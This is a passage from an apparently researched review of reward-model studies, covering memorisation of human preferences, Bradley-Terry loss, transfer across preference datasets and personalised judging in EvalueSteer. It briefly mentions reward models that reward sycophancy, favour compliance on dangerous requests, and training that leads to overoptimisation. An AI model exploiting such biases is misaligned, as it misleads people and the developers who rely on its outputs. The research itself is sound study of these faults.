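| | Community | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
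| | Community | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | PRISM | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| | Community | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

A group can have a large SHAP value and still explain little by itself, so the researchers also measured how well each group alone predicts memorisation. Strength of preference explained 21% of the variation in PRISM and 24% in Community Alignment. The identity of the model explained only 2% in PRISM, and length and complexity explained at most 1% in either dataset. Of the three main results, the one about strength of preference therefore has the firmest evidence.

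### Strong preferences and the Bradley-Terry loss

In PRISM, the strength of a preference is the difference between the two answers' ratings. The larger this margin, the more confidently the reward models predicted the rater's choice after training on the pair. On held-out pairs, the margin made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of the model's capacity to memorise. They think an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult or controversial ones.

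They suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss is responsible. The loss on a pair shrinks as the winner's lead grows, but it never quite reaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce it by widening the lead on a pair that the model already ranks correctly:

- Increasing a lead from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, a saving of 0.26, and leaves the ranking as it was.
- Turning a lead of −1 into a lead of 1 cuts the loss from 1.31 to 0.31, a saving of 1.00, and corrects the ranking.

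Improving one hard pair thus lowers the loss more than improving one easy pair. But if ten easy pairs share some property, a single change to the weights might widen the lead on all of them and lower the total loss by 2.6. So the loss favours easy pairs only when there are many of them or when small changes to the weights improve them, and the study did not measure whether either is true. Verhoeven and colleagues name the role of the loss as a priority for future research.

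Separate evidence suggests that the loss pushes scores too far apart. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry training makes the hidden states vary too much in size, and that this leads to overoptimisation. Larger hidden states can produce more extreme scores. The paper proposes penalising abnormally high or low scores.

Some of the pattern in PRISM probably also came from the set-up of the memorisation study. On PRISM, the researchers added a term to the loss that depends on the rater's margin, following Meta's Llama 2. In Llama 2's loss, this term requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when people's preference is stronger. (The formula printed in Verhoeven and colleagues' paper adds the margin where Llama 2 subtracts it, which looks like a slip.) Llama 2's developers had found that the term improves performance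 on clear-cut pairs and worsens it on similar ones.

Community Alignment has no ratings, and the researchers trained on it without this term. They estimated the strength of preference from how far people agreed when they saw the same prompt and answers, which happened in only about 2% of cases. Agreement affects how well a model can fit such pairs. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters prefer answer B, the average probability that the best-fitting model gives to the raters' actual choices is

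$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

On a unanimous pair, the figure can approach 1. This would make trained models do better on pairs with strong agreement even if the loss did not favour easy pairs. It does not explain why memorisation also rises with agreement.

"Easy" here means easy for the rater. Held-out models did little better on PRISM's high-margin pairs than on others, so these pairs were not especially easy for a reward model. A rater may feel strongly about an answer for political or religious reasons that the model cannot infer from the prompt. The model can then fit the choice only by memorising it, and the memorisation would be due more to missing information about the rater than to misused capacity.

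### Who wrote the answer, and who judged it

The reward models had no access to the names of PRISM's 21 language models, but they could recognise differences in style. They consistently scored some language models' answers higher than others', and their ranking of the language models closely matched the human ranking. They did worse on pairs where the rater had rejected an answer from a generally popular model. The drop was moderate if they had trained on the pair and much larger if they had not. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate certain styles with winning, then memorised the exceptions.

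In PRISM, this association is a reasonable guide, because people preferred some models to others. But it may not hold for other people or topics. Kirk and colleagues found that PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and that Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. The most popular model among US participants had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice against three others picked at random. A reward model that relies on the style of popular models would therefore often be wrong about individuals, and the association would be of little use if all the answers came from a new model.

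Reward models can't use this shortcut in Community Alignment, because all its answers come from one model. The rater's background was the second-strongest predictor of memorisation in that dataset, mainly because the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other raters in English proficiency or choice of topics, but they did find that almost all of them had been recruited in the second of two waves. Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited the first wave in April and May 2025, and the second in September and October to reach groups that were under-represented in the first.

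Verhoeven and colleagues therefore describe the recruitment wave as an artefact of the dataset that the reward models memorised. The data cannot establish this, because nearly everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education. These recruits made up about 13% of all raters, while second-wave recruits with more education made up only 1%. It is equally plausible that less-educated people often want different answers. The reward models also did worse on this group's pairs when they had trained on those pairs, as one would expect if a minority's preferences conflicted with the majority's. Under either explanation, a developer who measures accuracy on the people recruited first will overestimate accuracy on the people recruited later.

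### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

Length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to performance on held-out PRISM pairs as on training pairs (0.36 against 0.15). The reward models did well on held-out pairs when the rater had chosen the longer or more complex answer, and badly when the rater had chosen the shorter or simpler one. Training on a pair reduced this dependence. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the models apply "longer is better" as a general rule and memorise the exceptions, as in the second row of the invented example. The effect appeared even though PRISM's models had instructions to keep their answers short. In Community Alignment, length and complexity contributed twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs, but different measures of length had effects in different directions, so support for this rule comes mainly from PRISM.

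Pairs were also much easier for the reward models when only the chosen answer did what the user asked, and harder when the rater preferred a refusal. Answers with disclaimers were associated with more memorisation. The evidence about refusals is weaker for two reasons. Refusals were rare, since fewer than 2% of PRISM pairs differed in whether an answer refused outright and Community Alignment contained almost no refusals. A preference for the refusal also reduced performance on trained pairs as well as held-out ones. Still, a reward model that favours compliance by default would be least reliable on dangerous requests, where a refusal may be the better answer.

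People share these preferences to some extent. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher and refusals lower. But length and refusal, together with other features of formatting and phrasing, explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. Length and compliance are therefore weak guides to what a particular person will prefer.

To check their findings without relying on their own list of features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair using a few features learned from the data. GPT-5 then put those features into words. The PRISM pairs that reward models predicted well both with and without training tended to have long, neutral and compliant winners. The heavily memorised pairs tended to have very brief winners, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results in both conditions often concerned political controversies, where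 a reward model that gives each response the same score for all users can do little better. The features from Community Alignment were much harder to tell apart, and the researchers describe these results as tentative.

### Larger models and other kinds of judge

A reward model with 1 billion parameters is small, so Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. They used fewer training runs, including each pair in eight and leaving it out of two. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs, and the same groups of features mattered most. This suggests that the results hold for a modest increase in size, but both models are versions of Llama 3.2. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that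 they inherit value biases from the language models they are built on. Another family of models might therefore rely on different shortcuts.

The researchers also saved computation by training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones, in this case about 2% of all the parameters. Earlier studies generally found that models trained this way memorise less than fully trained models with the same performance, so ordinary reward models could memorise more.

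Stronger reward models have some of the same biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that they were still biased by length, sycophancy and the styles of particular language models. The paper did not measure memorisation, so its result supports the claim that reward models use these shortcuts, but not Verhoeven and colleagues' account of how training produces them.

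The evidence for that account is correlational. Long answers may also be more compliant or come from particular models. SHAP values show how the small prediction network used such overlapping features, but the reward models may have used them differently. The automatic annotations also introduce errors, except in strength of preference, model identity and the rater's background, which come from the datasets. A causal test would change one property and leave the others alone. Fein and colleagues came closer to such a test by finding directions in a reward model's internal activations that correspond to a bias, then adjusting the reward accordingly. This greatly reduced simple biases without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark, but it worked less well on complex ones.

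Verhoeven and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their study cannot show that these faults are unique to classifiers. A generative reward model trained on the same pairs might also learn to favour long, compliant answers. Another alternative, the implicit reward model, has no scoring layer and calculates its reward from the probabilities that a language model gives to an answer's words. Razin et al. (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the wording than classifiers do, and often generalise worse as a result, even on data like their training data.

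## Moving a reward model to data from other sources and raters

A shortcut such as favouring long answers may reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly on its own dataset but a great deal on another. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on comparisons from a different source. But a new source usually changes the texts, the raters and their instructions together, and each change can lower accuracy for a different reason. OpenAI's early experiments came closer to changing one thing at a time, and their results were encouraging.

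### New texts, then new labelers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labelers' preferences 62.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 66.5% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time, so the larger model had almost no room to improve. OpenAI had trained its labelers to judge a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original to someone who can't read the original. That standard applies to news as well as Reddit posts, so the experiment mainly tested generalisation to new texts.

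The reward model agreed with labelers almost as often as they agreed with one another, but it could still judge summaries differently. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger model preferred it 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

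Two years later, the InstructGPT project found that its reward models were only slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers left out of their training data. Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the project's screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. However, this tested the finished policy, not the reward models, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, a difference so clear that people with quite different tastes could agree on it.

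### Six datasets, tested on one another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests what happens when the texts, raters and instructions all change but the name of the criterion stays the same. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category. The datasets differ considerably. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

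| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length of preferred answer | Preferred answer is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Crowdworkers' choices | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings of several qualities | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Crowdworkers' choices | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preferences for the safer answer | 82 | 38% |
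| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 47 | 34% |

The paper is mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained large models as ordinary classifiers, using the datasets' own labels. The next two tables give the accuracy of these classifiers, averaged over three runs. The first figure in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second is for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

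| Tested on | Trained on Anthropic Helpful | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 71.3 / 69.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.5 / 75.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Tested on | Trained on Anthropic Harmless | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Trained on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
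| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 64.9 / 64.5 | 70.2 / 69.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 / 93.2 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 96.5 / 95.3 |
| RAIL | 90.2 / 87.5 | 81.2 / 81.5 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

On average, models trained on a different dataset from the test set's were 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the same one. The gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness gap is small because of PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on other datasets beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 3 to 7 points. Its training labels may be noisy, or three passes over them may have been too many. Without that test set, the average harmlessness gap is 5.9 points.

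The worst transfer was from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on thousands of HelpSteer3's comparisons did about as well there as always choosing the longer answer, which would score about 59%. A learned preference for length can't fully explain the drop, because the preferred answer tends to be longer in all three helpfulness datasets.

Larger models transferred better. The researchers also trained small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on the datasets' own labels. On helpfulness, the large Llama model beat the small one by an average of 3.6 points on the dataset they were trained on and 6.1 points on the others. For Qwen, the gaps were 1.4 and 2.9 points.

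Accuracy fell further in a second set of experiments. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested standard Bradley-Terry models, each trained on one of three collections: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, or Skywork. On each collection's test set, the models trained on the other two collections scored 9 to 19 points below the model trained on that collection. Some of this gap was probably due to a missing criterion, since Anthropic's data includes harmlessness and the other collections may contain little of it.

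### Anchoring a model to its starting point

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the small model first learns from the original labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, and the large model learns from those labels alone. This makes transfer somewhat worse, raising the average loss on other datasets from 5.2 to 6.4 points. In the worst case, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 falls from 61.0% to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful.

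The researchers suspected that training on one dataset pulls the large model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset, and away from general features it had before. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR), penalises this movement. They keep a frozen copy of the large model as it was before training and add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda\,\big[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big]$$

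$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $q$ is the small model's probability that answer $y_a$ beats $y_b$, and $p$ is the large model's. The answer $y$ has $n$ tokens. At token $t$, the model in training has final hidden state $h_t$, a list of $m$ numbers, and the frozen copy has final hidden state $h_t^{\text{ref}}$. $D$ is the average squared change in these numbers. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer.

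The anchoring strength $\lambda$ was 0.0001, the weakest of three settings tried. Stronger anchoring kept the representations closer to the original but lowered accuracy, so the model needed to change to learn the task.

ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. The comparisons used three measures: the large model's gain over its small teacher on the training dataset, its gain on each other dataset, and that second gain minus any loss on the training dataset. The 60 results are not independent, because ANCHOR never did worse than the teacher on the training dataset, so its second and third measures are always equal. By a simpler count, ANCHOR came closest to a model trained on the test dataset in 11 of 24 transfers, more often than any other method.

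Models trained on weak labels lost an average of 6.4 points on other datasets, and ANCHOR reduced this to 5.5. Ordinary classifiers trained on the datasets' own labels lose 5.2, so ANCHOR removed most of the extra loss caused by weak labels but not the loss that ordinary classifiers also have. The researchers applied ANCHOR only to models trained on weak labels, so it is untested on ordinary classifiers.

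The method also failed in some cases. When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, it scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its small teacher model. Changing the anchoring strength or the anchored layer did not help. Weak labels were not the main cause, because the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored below the teacher.

SEAM, a rival method, did much better on this transfer. In SEAM, the large model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the small model uses those reasons to choose the labels. The resulting Qwen model scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, 9 points above the model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels, but it scored 15 points below that model on HelpSteer3. SEAM showed the same trade-off in three of the four transfers to Anthropic Helpful. Learning another dataset's labels more faithfully can apparently make a model worse at predicting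 what Anthropic's crowdworkers chose.

### When "helpful" means two things

This would make sense if the datasets disagree about what is helpful. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what Bradley-Terry training learns from a dataset without assuming that the raters have true underlying scores. Let $\omega$ be the probability in the dataset that one answer beats another when the two are compared. The paper proves that, apart from constants, the training loss is the average KL divergence between $\omega$ and the model's predicted preference, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair.

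The model is therefore fitted to the preference in its own dataset, whatever that preference is called. If HelpSteer3's annotators and Anthropic's crowdworkers would rank the same two answers differently, a model that has learned HelpSteer3 perfectly will get the crowdworkers' ranking wrong. The theorem also doesn't rule out ordinary learning errors. Pairs that never appear in the dataset have no weight in the loss, so the data doesn't directly determine how the model ranks them.

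A rough calculation shows how much disagreement would be enough. Suppose the HelpSteer3 model could predict its own annotators' choices on Anthropic's pairs with 72.6% accuracy, which is what the Llama model trained on Anthropic's data achieves for the crowdworkers. If the two groups wanted opposite answers on a share $c$ of these pairs, and the model's errors were equally common on all of them, its accuracy against the crowdworkers' choices would be

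$$(1-c)\times 0.726 + c \times 0.274$$

This equals the observed 61.0% when $c$ is about 0.26, so disagreement on about a quarter of the pairs could explain the whole drop without any failure of learning.

Disagreement on that scale is plausible. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and they were choosing between short conversational replies. HelpSteer3's preferred answers are seven times as long, and UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model. Helpfulness also combines several qualities, which raters can weigh differently. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier HelpSteer dataset that rates helpfulness separately from correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It tests whether a simple classifier can predict each rating from a reward model's hidden state, and finds that reward models have difficulty capturing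 all these qualities at once.

The cross-dataset results can't show how much of the loss comes from disagreement between raters and how much from poor learning, because prompts, answer styles and labelling policies all vary together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* acknowledges this in part. Separating the two would require asking one dataset's raters to judge another dataset's pairs. If the raters also disagreed with the existing labels, the reward model would not be at fault, and training it better on the same data would not help.

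### Broader tests, and why they disagree

Another way to avoid the problem is to have one judge label a wide range of material. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for 37 kinds of request that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. It uses about 3,200 prompts from real users and answers from 14 language models. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good answer should have, then scored the answers against them. GPT-4's preferences matched human ones on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

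The qualities that make a response good depend on the request. People want summaries to be concise, but not necessarily stories. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for compassion. A classifier can in principle learn these distinctions, because the prompt shows which case applies.

The classifiers' accuracy varied between models and between kinds of preference. Eurus-RM-7B, the best on helpfulness, ranked 82% of helpfulness pairs correctly but only 69% of harmlessness pairs. On requests about sex, some of the leading models exceeded 70% accuracy and others did worse than chance. Scores also fell by an average of 17.5% when a model had to rank the best answer above several others instead of one.

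Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten models, and conclude that a reward model can hardly be competitive at both. That inference is doubtful, because choosing models for their high overall scores tends to produce a negative correlation. A model that is weak on one goal makes the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their results, the correlation is about +0.67.

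A fixed test set also contains many pairs that every good model ranks correctly, and these do nothing to separate the models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for pairs on which two reward models, $A$ and $B$, disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then choose the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ that maximise

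$$\Big|\,\big[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)\big]\,\Big|$$

If $A$ prefers the first answer by 0.6 and $B$ prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. The researchers compared ten reward models on answers to 1,000 rewritten benchmark prompts. For each of the 45 possible pairings of models, they took the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancy, which required only 450 judgments. Claude Sonnet 4 made these judgments, and it agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200.

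Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it does far better on RewardBench 2, a standard fixed test. These percentages cover only pairs that two models rank in opposite ways, so they can differ widely from ordinary accuracies. Exactly one of the two models agrees with the judge on each such pair, so the average over all models must be close to 50%. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, models $A$ and $B$ are both right on 870 and both wrong on 70, while $A$ alone is right on 40 and $B$ alone on 20. Their accuracies are 91% and 89%, but on the 60 disputed pairs they score 67% and 33%.

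The rescaling may also favour some models. If a few extreme scores squeeze the rest of $B$'s scores into a narrow range, the largest discrepancies will mostly be on pairs of responses that $A$ scores far apart and $B$ scores close together. The test then consists mostly of pairs with a large gap between $A$'s scores, and $A$ is probably right most often on those pairs.

Three reward models appear in both studies, which rank them in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues rank Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B first, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B second and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B third. Luo and colleagues rank the Gemma model well ahead of the other two, which are close together. The studies use different prompts, answers, judges and methods of choosing pairs, so neither ranking disproves the other, but a developer could not rely on either to pick a reward model for a new use.

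Unlike those two studies, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the candidate answers the same while changing which one is right. Zhou and Li start with several answers and write prompts that each make a different answer the only suitable choice. They also paraphrase every prompt twice, because users express the same preference in different words. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right answer first only 49.27% of the time. The prompt conveys which preference applies, so these models often failed to use information they had.

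## Telling a reward model what the user values: the EvalueSteer test

The prompts in RMGAP only implied what the user wanted, but a developer can instead describe the user in the prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving reward models a long profile of a user's beliefs and tastes, then asking which of two answers that user would prefer. The best model was right at most about 75% of the time, although a strong model could easily identify the right answer when given only the relevant parts of the profile.

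### 288 users and 576 pairs of answers

The beliefs come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Ghate and colleagues used ten of its questions to place about 94,000 respondents on two scales. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life first. The researchers picked 18 respondents with different combinations of values and rewrote their survey answers as up to about 200 statements, such as "I have confidence in the police".

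They then gave each user preferences about style. A user prefers answers that are long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or formal. That makes 16 combinations, and pairing each with the 18 sets of beliefs gives 288 users.

The questions are 24 opening messages from PRISM, each matched to a survey question. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each message, taking different sides on the survey question without mentioning it. It then rewrote both answers in each of the eight styles. Each style scale, such as length, therefore has four answers per message, which form six pairs. Across the four scales, this gives 24 × 4 × 6 = 576 different pairs. Judging each pair for all 288 users gives 165,888 comparisons, all based on only 24 questions.

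The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose the intended answer when shown just the relevant statements about values and style. Three annotators on the team checked 200 of the answers and rated 98.6% of them acceptable.

### One user and one question

One user's profile contains more than 100 statements. The user trusts strangers, has confidence in the press, would not want immigrants as neighbours and thinks that immigration fills important job vacancies. The line "God is not important in my life" appears near the end. The user also likes long, complex, tentative and warm answers.

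The question is "Should I believe in God?" Answer A calls belief a personal decision and describes people who find meaning in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophies. Answer B describes faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance. Both are long, so the choice depends only on the line about God, and A is correct.

The table shows all six pairs for this user when the answers vary in length. It also shows how well a model would do if it followed only the user's values or only the user's style preferences, and guessed when these did not favour either answer.

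| Answers in the pair | Correct choice | Following values only | Following style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and long, religious and long | Secular | Right | Guess |
| Secular and short, religious and short | Secular | Right | Guess |
| Secular and long, religious and short | Secular | Right | Right |
| Secular and short, religious and long | Secular | Right | Wrong |
| Secular and long, secular and short | Long | Guess | Right |
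| Religious and long, religious and short | Long | Guess | Right |

A model that followed the user's values perfectly would therefore score about 83%, and one that followed their style preferences perfectly would score about 67%. These scores are better benchmarks than 100% for a model that is given only half of the user's profile.

### Accuracy with and without the profile

Ghate and colleagues tested four LLM judges (general language models prompted to choose between the answers) and two trained classifiers from the Skywork family. They gave each model no profile, only the user's values, only the user's style preferences, or both. When they gave both, the prompt either set no priority, put values first, or put style first. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, leaving out results for the style-first prompt.

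| Model | No profile | Values only | Style only | Both, no priority | Both, values first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 46 | 66 | 62 | 71 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini (judge) | 44 | 62 | 61 | 66 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 43 | 57 | 55 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (judge) | 51 | 53 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Skywork-Qwen-3-8B (classifier) | 45 | 53 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 46 | 50 | 58 | 57 | 56 |

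Each prompt also had a version that asked the judges to reason in writing first. With reasoning and values first, GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 74%, the best average in the study. The 75% in the headline result is its score for one group, users with secular and survival values.

The model may choose wrongly because it ignores the profile, misses the relevant line in it, or gives that line too little weight.

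### Ignoring the profile

The classifiers made little use of the users' values. Including them raised Skywork-Llama's accuracy by only 4 points and Skywork-Qwen's by 7, when perfect use would have added nearly 40. The classifiers made much better use of the profile's four lines about style, reaching 58% and 60% against a yardstick of 67%. A likely reason for the gap is that ordinary preference data doesn't describe the rater's beliefs, so classifiers aren't trained to use such descriptions.

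The test included Llama 3.1 8B as a judge and a Skywork classifier of the same name and size, which allows a rough comparison. The judge gained about 14 points from the values, while the classifier gained 4. But the classifier was better with style alone, and Skywork-Qwen did slightly better than both small judges when it had the full profile without a stated priority. The results don't establish that classifiers as such are worse at using a profile, because the clearest divide is between the two commercial judges and all the other models.

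A model that ignores the profile relies on its default preferences. Without any profile, the models tended to choose answers that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They leaned strongly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression. They disagreed more about abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. They also tended to prefer formal, harder-to-read answers, and all but Gemini preferred long ones. GPT-4.1-Mini clearly preferred confident answers too.

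These defaults may explain why five of the six models scored below 50% without a profile. Exactly half the users prefer each style, so every model averages 50% on the pairs that differ only in style. Skywork-Qwen scored 45% overall, so it must have scored about 43% on the pairs that differ in values, which means its defaults went against the users' recorded values more often than not. Even with a profile, models were generally 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

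Further preference training may not remove such leanings. Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of preference data and found that the underlying language model's influence was "surprisingly durable". They measured different values from those in EvalueSteer, so this is only indirect evidence about the secular leaning. *Reward Model Perspectives* also found reward models poorly aligned with several demographic groups' opinions on controversial topics.

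### Missing the line that matters

Ghate and colleagues report over 99% accuracy when a model sees only the relevant preferences, about 25 points above the best result with a full profile. They take the gap as evidence that reward models have trouble picking out what is relevant. But accuracy is near-perfect because they kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions. GPT-4.1 was not one of the six models tested, and none of the eleven prompts gave those six only the relevant facts. A small classifier might fail even if the profile contained only the relevant line, such as "God is not important in my life".

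Better evidence comes from the prompts that asked for written reasoning, which told the judge to identify the relevant parts of the profile first. When the profile contained only the values, this raised GPT-4.1-Mini's score from about 62% to 67% and Qwen 2.5's from 53% to 58%. It did not help GPT-4.1-Mini when the profile contained only the four lines about style, which are easy to search. One would expect both results if searching was part of the problem. Reasoning did not help Gemini or Llama, but the researchers switched off Gemini's built-in thinking and capped its output at 800 tokens, which may have limited its performance.

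In one case, GPT-4.1-Mini chose the religious answer to "Should I believe in God?" for a secular user, then switched to the correct answer when it reasoned in writing and cited the line about God in the user's profile. But the profile also said that the user thought children should learn religious faith, so it gave some support to both answers.

In another case, the correct answer to a question about abortion stressed the sanctity of life. GPT-4.1-Mini chose it by citing the user's views on religion, family and neighbours, but never mentioned the user's view of abortion, which determined the correct answer. Inferring one opinion from others works for people whose views follow a familiar pattern. It would fail for a secular person who opposes abortion, for whom a detailed profile should be most useful.

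### Weighing style above values

One of the six pairs makes the model choose between an answer with the user's preferred values and one with their preferred style. When the prompt set no priority between values and style, all six models chose the preferred style significantly more often, by an average of 33 percentage points (roughly 66% to 34%). Skywork-Qwen had the largest gap, at 46.6 points.

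The profiles contain far more text about values than about style, which might make the relevant belief hard to pick out. So Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four value statements and four style statements, including at least one relevant belief. The models still favoured style, so profile length can't be the whole explanation.

Telling the models to put values first hardly helped. Without written reasoning, the instruction raised the two commercial judges' overall accuracy by less than a point and slightly lowered the accuracy of both classifiers. With reasoning, it raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by almost 3 points, which suggests that the model could apply a priority once it had identified the considerations involved.

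Poor weighing of values against style still explains only part of the errors. The two conflict in one of every six pairs, so a model that always sided with style would get about 17% of all pairs wrong this way. With no priority set, Skywork-Qwen got 37% of all pairs wrong. About 12 of those 37 percentage points came from conflicting pairs. The other 25 came from pairs in which values and style did not conflict, where the model must have missed or misread something.

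Choosing style over values may also not always be an error. When the prompt sets no priority, the benchmark marks the answer that fits the user's values as correct, but the user never asked for values to come first. A line such as "They prefer detailed, comprehensive explanations" describes the answer the user wants, whereas "God is not important in my life" describes a belief, from which the model has to infer what kind of answer would suit the user. Someone with that belief might still want to read a good case for faith. A principle that tells the model how to judge answers would remove the need for that inference, and learning from the user's own choices would provide evidence of what they want instead of relying on an assumption.

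### Synthetic users and newer tests

The researchers took beliefs from survey respondents and assumed that each respondent would prefer the answer closer to those beliefs. No actual user chose between the answers. The less suitable answer could also be merely more neutral, on abortion for example, rather than opposed to the respondent's beliefs. The controlled design lets researchers separate values from style, which ordinary preference data seldom allows, but it can't show how often a reward model would satisfy real people.

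The filtering probably made the test easier than real use, since it removed conversations that GPT-4.1 found ambiguous. It may also have favoured GPT-4.1-Mini, a smaller model from the same series. The six models tested were small or inexpensive ones from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the strongest judges of late 2026 could use the same profiles.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a later benchmark, found a similar weakness. Its paired answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and state-of-the-art reward models "struggle significantly" on it. A reward model's score also correlates strongly with the quality of the answers a policy produces with that model's help, whether the model picks the best of several answers or supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. EvalueSteer, by contrast, tested only the choice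 between two fixed answers.

Models that write answers seem to make better use of a description of the user. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gave six language models instructions based on user profiles and scored their answers using estimates of each user's tastes. For the intended user, the tailored answers beat the same model's ordinary answers by 0.96 to 1.3 logits on average. A lead of 1 logit on the Bradley-Terry scale means about a 73% chance of being preferred. For the average user, the tailored answers were no better than ordinary ones, and with one model they were 0.23 logits worse. A reward model that ignored the profile would therefore tend to score tailored answers only slightly higher than ordinary ones, or even lower.

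## Training classifiers on much more preference data

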